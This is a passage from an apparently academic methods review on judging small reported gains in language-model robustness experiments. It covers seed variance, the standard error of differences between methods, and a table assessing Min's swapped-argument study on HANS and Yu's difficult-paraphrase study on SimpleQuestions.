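The number of runs matters because some reported gains are small. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a new training seed alone moved a consistency score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, as much as adding a reward for consistency did. If a score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two methods with m runs each has a standard error of

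s × √(2/m).

If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and each method is run five times, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is about 1.3 points, so a gain of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

The next table applies the six conditions to the experiments by Min and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

| Condition | Swapped subjects and objects (Min) | Difficult paraphrases (Yu) |
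|---|---|---|
| Unseen types of change | Large gains on two untrained constructions, little on passives | New paraphrasers and a new dataset, but only paraphrases |
| Original accuracy | Unchanged at 84% | No figure after training |
| Undersensitivity | Fell on most word-order tests | Not tested |
| Plain stronger model | Not compared at the time | Not compared after training |
| Several runs | 15 with the swaps, 100 without | One figure per test |
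| Equal computation | Under 0.5% more training data | No control trained on the original questions |

Min and colleagues' result is a real gain for BERT on a particular weakness, but the model became less accurate on HANS examples where the second sentence does follow from the first. The gain also matters less now that stronger models are available. One model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary data scored 98.9% on the part of HANS where BERT had improved.

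Yu and colleagues' gain of 8 to 13 points in strict accuracy on SimpleQuestions is probably too large to be luck, but its cause is uncertain. Fine-tuning on the original questions alone might have produced much of it by teaching the model the kind of answer the dataset uses. Undersensitivity could also have contributed. If the model had learned to reply "English" whenever a question asked for a language, it would give the same answer to all eight paraphrases, and strict accuracy would rise whenever English was right. Fine-tuning a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same number of original questions would test the first explanation, and adding test questions in which a different name changes the correct answer would test the second.
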